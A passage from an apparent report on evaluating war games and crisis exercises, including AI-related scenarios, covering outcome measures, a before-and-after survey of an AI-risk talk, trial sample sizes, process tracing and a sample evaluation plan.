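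- **Escalation through adjudication.** The referee makes the crisis worse, not the players.
- **Failure of strategic imagination.** The models miss options that people would think of.

Matlin adds that ordinary benchmarks can't show that a model is safe in this role. For now, Matlin would use open-ended war games only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

Demanding a safety case seems right when somebody wants to act on the results of automated games, but it would be excessive for a model that only drafts a scenario or suggests options for people to discuss. One objection is that human games have never met this standard. Nobody wrote a safety case for Sigma or Millennium Challenge, and both had serious faults. But everyone knew that a person had made the rulings in those games, and LeMay could attack the umpires by name. Officials may question a thousand automated games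 less because they look like data.

The CSIS game for members of Congress needed no safety case as practice against a difficult opponent, but it might need one if lawmakers tested bills against the AI agent playing Beijing, as CSIS suggests, and changed the bills in response. The case could begin with a blind test in which specialists on the Chinese military compare the agent's moves with those of human experts playing the same side. CSIS would then rerun the game with different instructions, and lawmakers could ignore any weakness in a bill that appeared under only one set of instructions.

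## How can one tell whether an exercise worked?

Lawmakers who rerun a game with different instructions learn whether its result is stable, but not whether the game did any good. Organisers can find that out only if they decide beforehand what they expect the game to achieve. It might produce knowledge, change its players, or lead them to act together. Each outcome needs its own measures, but most published evaluations concentrate on whether participants liked the exercise and learned something from it.

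### What to measure

If an exercise has produced knowledge, its findings should recur when other people play. Suppose three groups of ministers all conclude that they need the power to take a model offline. Three groups are too few to show that most would reach this conclusion, because a need that only 37 per cent of such groups would raise has a one-in-20 chance of coming up in all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If ten groups out of ten raise it, the equivalent figure is 74 per cent. Recurrence may not settle the matter if people can blame how the game was run, as LeMay could still blame the umpires after Sigma's results had recurred for years. Somebody who did not design the game should therefore count the findings, and the organisers should change the facilitator and the scenario between runs.

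Organisers can find out whether players have changed by asking them the same questions before the game, just after it and six months later. The questions should cover beliefs, confidence and contacts. Contacts are the easiest to check. Each player lists the people in other organisations whom they could ring in an emergency, and six months later says which ones they have rung. Confidence is harder to interpret, because a rise is only good if the player has also become more accurate. Organisers can test accuracy with factual questions, such as which laws apply to a foreign company, or with short-run forecasts graded by Brier score.

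Joint action leaves records, such as completed tasks, signed agreements and budget changes. If the organisers wrote down who would do what by when, anyone can count the finished tasks, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry did for Cygnus. Signatures are easier to count but may mean little, so an evaluator should also record what each signatory gave up. A ministry that discovers a gap in March may be unable to fund a remedy until the next year's budget, so six months is too soon to call a lack of spending a failure.

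### What evaluators usually measure

People who evaluate training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: how participants reacted, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and what resulted for their organisation. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 13 studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies measured reactions and ten measured learning, but only two looked at later behaviour and three at results. One study was a randomised trial with 83 paramedic students, who took their last test a week after the exercise.

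Public health agencies have evaluated their exercises in much the same way. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies. Ten evaluated a single exercise, and many relied on the reflections of the people who had developed it. Only two of the 15 gave adequate information on every point of the reviewers' quality checklist. In one of the better designs, researchers surveyed participants in a smallpox exercise again one month and six months later. In an earlier, larger review, Skryabina and colleagues called the published evidence of long-term effects "very limited".

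An organiser can learn from a satisfaction survey that the briefing was too long or that half the room had nothing to do, but very little about the exercise's later effects. Self-reported learning is only slightly better evidence of these effects. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, staff said they felt much better prepared to handle an outbreak, but the researchers did not check whether anyone's practice changed.

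Longer follow-up is possible, though. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, a 2026 review, includes six studies that tracked participants over time, and some gains in knowledge lasted six months. In one of its most useful examples, staff who held a weekly "disaster huddle" of about seven minutes became more accurate over 26 weeks at deciding which patients to treat first. A cyber agency and an AI company could rehearse a phone call weekly and, with almost no extra effort, measure how long it takes to reach the right person.

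Evaluators of AI exercises have published less. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) studied what Intelligence Rising's facilitators had learned, and promised a separate evaluation of the participants, by Mani and others. Their study came out in a journal in February 2025, but the participant evaluation does not seem to have come out, although CSER's surveys of players may already contain much of the data for it.

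### An evening at Harvard

There is a before-and-after survey about AI risk for a public talk. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

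*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an event attended by about 180. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

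That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but most people did not move at all. Respondents chose between seven ranges, and the median shifted from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one up. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and six went down. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
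|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it.)

The survey does show that answers shifted during the evening and that the shift was not random. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split as lopsided as 29 to six would occur about once in 8,600 tries. News from outside is also an unlikely cause, because hardly any can have reached the audience in the short time between the two surveys.

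The two surveys don't show why the answers changed. Some people may have found the argument convincing, while others may have given the answer the speaker obviously hoped for, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody asked them again in September, so the change may have lasted only a week. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

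The audience was also unusually worried about AI. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their average estimate of the risk was three times that of AI researchers who had answered a similar question. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how sceptical officials would respond. Kestin, the interviewer, and Soares, the speaker, acknowledge most of these limits.

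A higher estimate is evidence that the exercise persuaded people, but not that it improved their judgement. An equally skilful sceptic might have lowered the same audience's estimate by six points the next evening, and that event would have looked just as successful in a survey. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident too, and take this as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs, but people also become more confident when they come to believe something false.

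Before the talk, people's estimates did not depend significantly on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates. The event therefore opened a gap between newcomers and people familiar with the arguments, which should worry anyone who wants to build a coalition, because a coalition needs both groups.

### What to compare a game with

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of a game from other influences, but many evaluations lack one. World Climate's survey had none, and neither did *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, a study of South Korean nurses whose organisers could not get access to more hospitals during the pandemic.

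Comparing players with people who did not play is useful but not enough, because volunteers differ from everyone else. Suppose 70 per cent of players support an inspection treaty after a game, against 50 per cent of similar officials who did not play. If an earlier survey found support of 65 per cent among the players and 48 per cent among the others, most of that 20-point gap existed before the game. The players gained five points and the others gained two, so the best estimate of the game's effect is three points. That estimate is too high if people who sign up for such games were already moving towards support faster than the others.

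Random assignment deals with this problem. The organisers draw lots among everyone who has accepted an invitation to decide who plays. Busy officials may resent losing the draw, so the organisers can put the losers on a waiting list and let them play six months later, after they have answered the same questions as the players.

Comparing players with people on a waiting list shows only whether the game is better than nothing. A stronger test would compare the game with a briefing for ministers by the same experts, followed by a long lunch, which might produce just as many useful contacts for much less money. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that most grants from the Pentagon's special fund for war games were between $200,000 and $500,000.

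### How many games a trial needs

A trial of a war game needs more players than most organisers expect. Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, which statisticians conventionally call medium. If players' answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, this means a difference of ten points between those who played and those who had the briefing. The researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 per cent chance of seeing one that is. The number of people they need on each side of the comparison is roughly

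*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

A small correction makes it 64. This would be enough if every player's answer were independent, but people at the same table hear the same arguments and live through the same events, so their answers resemble each other. Fifteen players from one game therefore provide less information than 15 strangers. The adjustment, called the design effect, depends on the number of players per game, *m*, and the correlation between their answers, *ρ*:

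1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4

With 15 players and a correlation of 0.1, each side needs 64 × 2.4 ≈ 154 people, which means 11 games. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | People per side | Games per side |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 154 | 11 |
| Eight players per game instead of 15 | 109 | 14 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 333 | 23 |
| Effect of a quarter of a standard deviation | about 610 | 41 |

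People also stop answering surveys. If only ten players in each game reply after six months, the design effect falls to 1.9, because fewer answers come from the same game. Each side then needs 122 replies, or 13 games. Asking the same questions before the game can reduce these numbers considerably, because researchers can then adjust for each person's initial answers.

RAND runs enough sessions to do this. An institute that holds one game a year could not, and it should not present its feedback forms as a substitute. Several small organisers could agree on the same questionnaire and pool their results. Null results from small trials are also hard to interpret. For example, CSIS observed no effect in its randomised crisis games, but that means little unless one knows how small an effect the games could have detected.

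### War games as experiments

Some research, including the CSIS games, uses random assignment to study how people make decisions. The researchers vary the scenario and treat the players' decisions as data. This method tests the knowledge that a game produces, but it does not measure whether playing benefited the participants.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one of the largest examples, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power whose neighbour had seized part of its territory. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Each team was randomly assigned the ability to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system by hacking it, a vulnerability to the same attack, both, or neither. Every team chose from the same 16 actions and explained its plan in writing.

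In the second scenario, 21 per cent of teams that could hack the enemy and had a safe command system themselves used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that could hack the enemy but were also vulnerable. No other team did. Overconfidence in their own attack seems to have been more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. Many experts had feared that a country with a vulnerable command system would strike first, before it lost the ability to, but vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Some teams did respond to it by letting junior commanders or machines launch the missiles, which creates a different danger.

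The evidence on nuclear use is weaker than the number of players makes it look. Teams made the decisions, so the sample is 115 teams, not 580 players. Only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the result rests on about ten teams at most. The comparison was also less clean than intended, because just over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. This surprised the researchers, and it may be their most interesting result, because it shows that people already had so much faith in hacking that they assumed they could do it.

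To keep the teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues left out both an opponent and any adjudication, and told players that the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first. This removed the risk of a biased umpire, but also the consequences of the players' choices. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends war games for studying rare events and stresses how closely players' behaviour can resemble real decisions. As Tecott summarises the argument in *Article Review 157* (2022), one reason for the resemblance is that players face the results of their own choices. The cyber game gave that up to make the comparison fair, which was probably right for studying first reactions but would be wrong for studying whether a treaty survives cheating.

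Tecott, who taught at the US Naval War College, accepts that researchers could learn something about causes from well-designed, repeated games. But she doubts that games resemble reality closely enough to show how leaders would act when millions of lives are at stake. She advises against using a war game where real data are easy to get.

Real data on AI crises are scarce, and some existing findings from games would be easy to test by experiment. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game said their choice of partners depended on who had attacked. To test this, researchers could tell a third of the groups on the first day that China was responsible, tell another third that rogue AI agents were, and leave the rest not knowing. They would then count how many groups in each third asked Beijing for help within the first hour. If the numbers were about the same, faster attribution would matter less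 to diplomacy than those players believed.

### Tracing a decision back to a game

Random assignment works badly when the outcome is a single decision, such as a country's budget or its signing of a treaty, because there is no comparable decision made without the game. Researchers then have to reconstruct how the decision was made and look for signs that the game influenced it, a method called process tracing. For each piece of evidence, they compare how likely it would be if the game had mattered with how likely it would be if it hadn't.

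Suppose three governments and an AI company sign an agreement on when to suspend a dangerous model, a year after their officials played a game together. A researcher starts with a 20 per cent chance that the game made the difference. A participant then says that it was crucial. People often say this, so the researcher judges the statement 80 per cent likely if the game mattered and 50 per cent likely if it didn't. That raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 1.6 to 4, or a 29 per cent chance. The researcher then finds a draft that players wrote on the day of the game, with an unusual clause that reappears word for word in the agreement. If such a find is 40 per cent likely when the game mattered and 2 per cent likely when it didn't, the draft alone would raise the chance from 20 to 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but documents from the time are typically much stronger evidence than participants'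 later accounts, which is why George Ball's memo about Sigma counts for more than the Berlin players' memories.

Pentagon officials told GAO that it is difficult to link any one war game to a policy outcome, because games should run in series and alongside other kinds of analysis. That is a fair point, but it makes bad games hard to criticize. The US Space Force credits its Schriever games, which began in 2001, with influencing the National Space Policy and several other strategies. It may be right, but it has a stake in the claim because it runs the games. To test the claim, a researcher could take one sentence of the policy, find out who first drafted it, and check whether that person had played in a game or read its report.

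Researchers often lack the records to tell whether an exercise worked. The Pentagon set up a shared repository for its war games in 2015, but most organisations do not have to use it. Some officials complained that it was hard to navigate, and several who work on war games did not know it existed. The US Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon cannot analyse many games on the same subject together because its data are scattered. The scattered data also make it almost impossible to count the games that changed nothing.

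GAO identified 13 principles of quality that ten war-gaming guides share. They cover how to design, run and document a game, but a game could follow all of them without affecting anyone. Around 2020, five years after the Pentagon's leaders had set out to revive war gaming, an article in War on the Rocks said that nobody yet knew whether the games were working. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, still criticized the lack of measures of effectiveness. The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, but according to GAO's latest update it has carried out only three, all on training and qualifications for the staff who run games. The recommendation on sharing data remains open.

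Occasionally a real emergency tests an exercise. British health workers and emergency planners had practised for a suicide bombing followed by a gun attack before a suicide bomber struck the Manchester Arena in May 2017. According to a study that Prashanth and colleagues summarise, participants used what they had learned, and the health system spread casualties among hospitals more effectively. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire filled in on the day of the exercise. The exercise probably helped one part of the response, but nobody can know how the same staff would have managed without it, and a public inquiry later found serious failures of coordination between the emergency services at the scene.

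### An evaluation plan for one series

Suppose a university wants to run a series of exercises about criminals who use a commercial AI model to attack hospitals. It invites 390 people from governments, AI companies, hospitals and power companies in three countries. At least a third of them doubt that AI needs special rules. The organisers form 26 mixed groups of 15 and choose 13 by lot to play a four-hour game. The other 13 spend that time on a briefing about the same attack, a discussion and lunch.

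Both kinds of session end with half an hour in which participants list tasks, each with a name and a date. If only the players made such a list, the organisers could not tell whether the game or the list had produced the results. Colleagues from the same office should attend the same kind of session where possible, because a player who tells the others about the game will make the two groups more alike.

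A separate team, which the organisers cannot overrule, runs the surveys, reads the notes and checks the tasks. GAO heard from military officials about a game by an aerospace contractor that seemed to promote systems the contractor was selling, and people who sell exercises have a similar interest in finding that exercises work. Before the first session, the team publishes its questions, its method of analysis and the results that would count as failure:

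| Outcome | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Needs that outside readers find in the notes of at least nine of the 13 games | The organisers had already written down every one of them in a sealed list |
| Accuracy | A factual quiz on the law and on other organisations' real positions, with a confidence rating for each answer | Players become more confident than people at the briefings, but no more accurate |
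| Contacts | People in other organisations whom participants have contacted about AI incidents within six months | Players have contacted no more people than those at the briefings |
| Disagreement | Support for a trigger for joint action, among worried and sceptical participants separately | The two camps end up further apart than they started |
| Joint action | Groups that finish at least half their tasks within six months, with documents to prove it | Game groups do no better than briefing groups |
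| Agreement | Organisations that sign a trigger within a year | None sign, or only those that had supported one beforehand |

With six measures, a useless game would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing to work on at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, if the measures are independent), so the team has to name its main measure in advance. Contacts are the best choice, because the trial is large enough to detect a medium effect on them and because a coalition needs them whatever its members believe about AI.

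Joint action matters more, but the trial can detect only a large effect on it, because each group counts as a single observation. If nine of the 13 game groups finished half their tasks and three of the briefing groups did, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. If eight game groups did, against three briefing groups, the chance would be about one in nine, and the team should describe the result as promising but uncertain. If any organisations sign a trigger, the team traces the text back through its drafts.

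The team reports on each stage within 90 days, the deadline the US Marine Corps has set itself for publishing unclassified reports on its main war games. It also lists who declined to come and how many people stopped answering. The organisers should decide before the first session what to do if the game fails. If players make no more contacts and finish no more tasks than people at the briefings, the university should drop the game and keep the briefing, the task list and the lunch.
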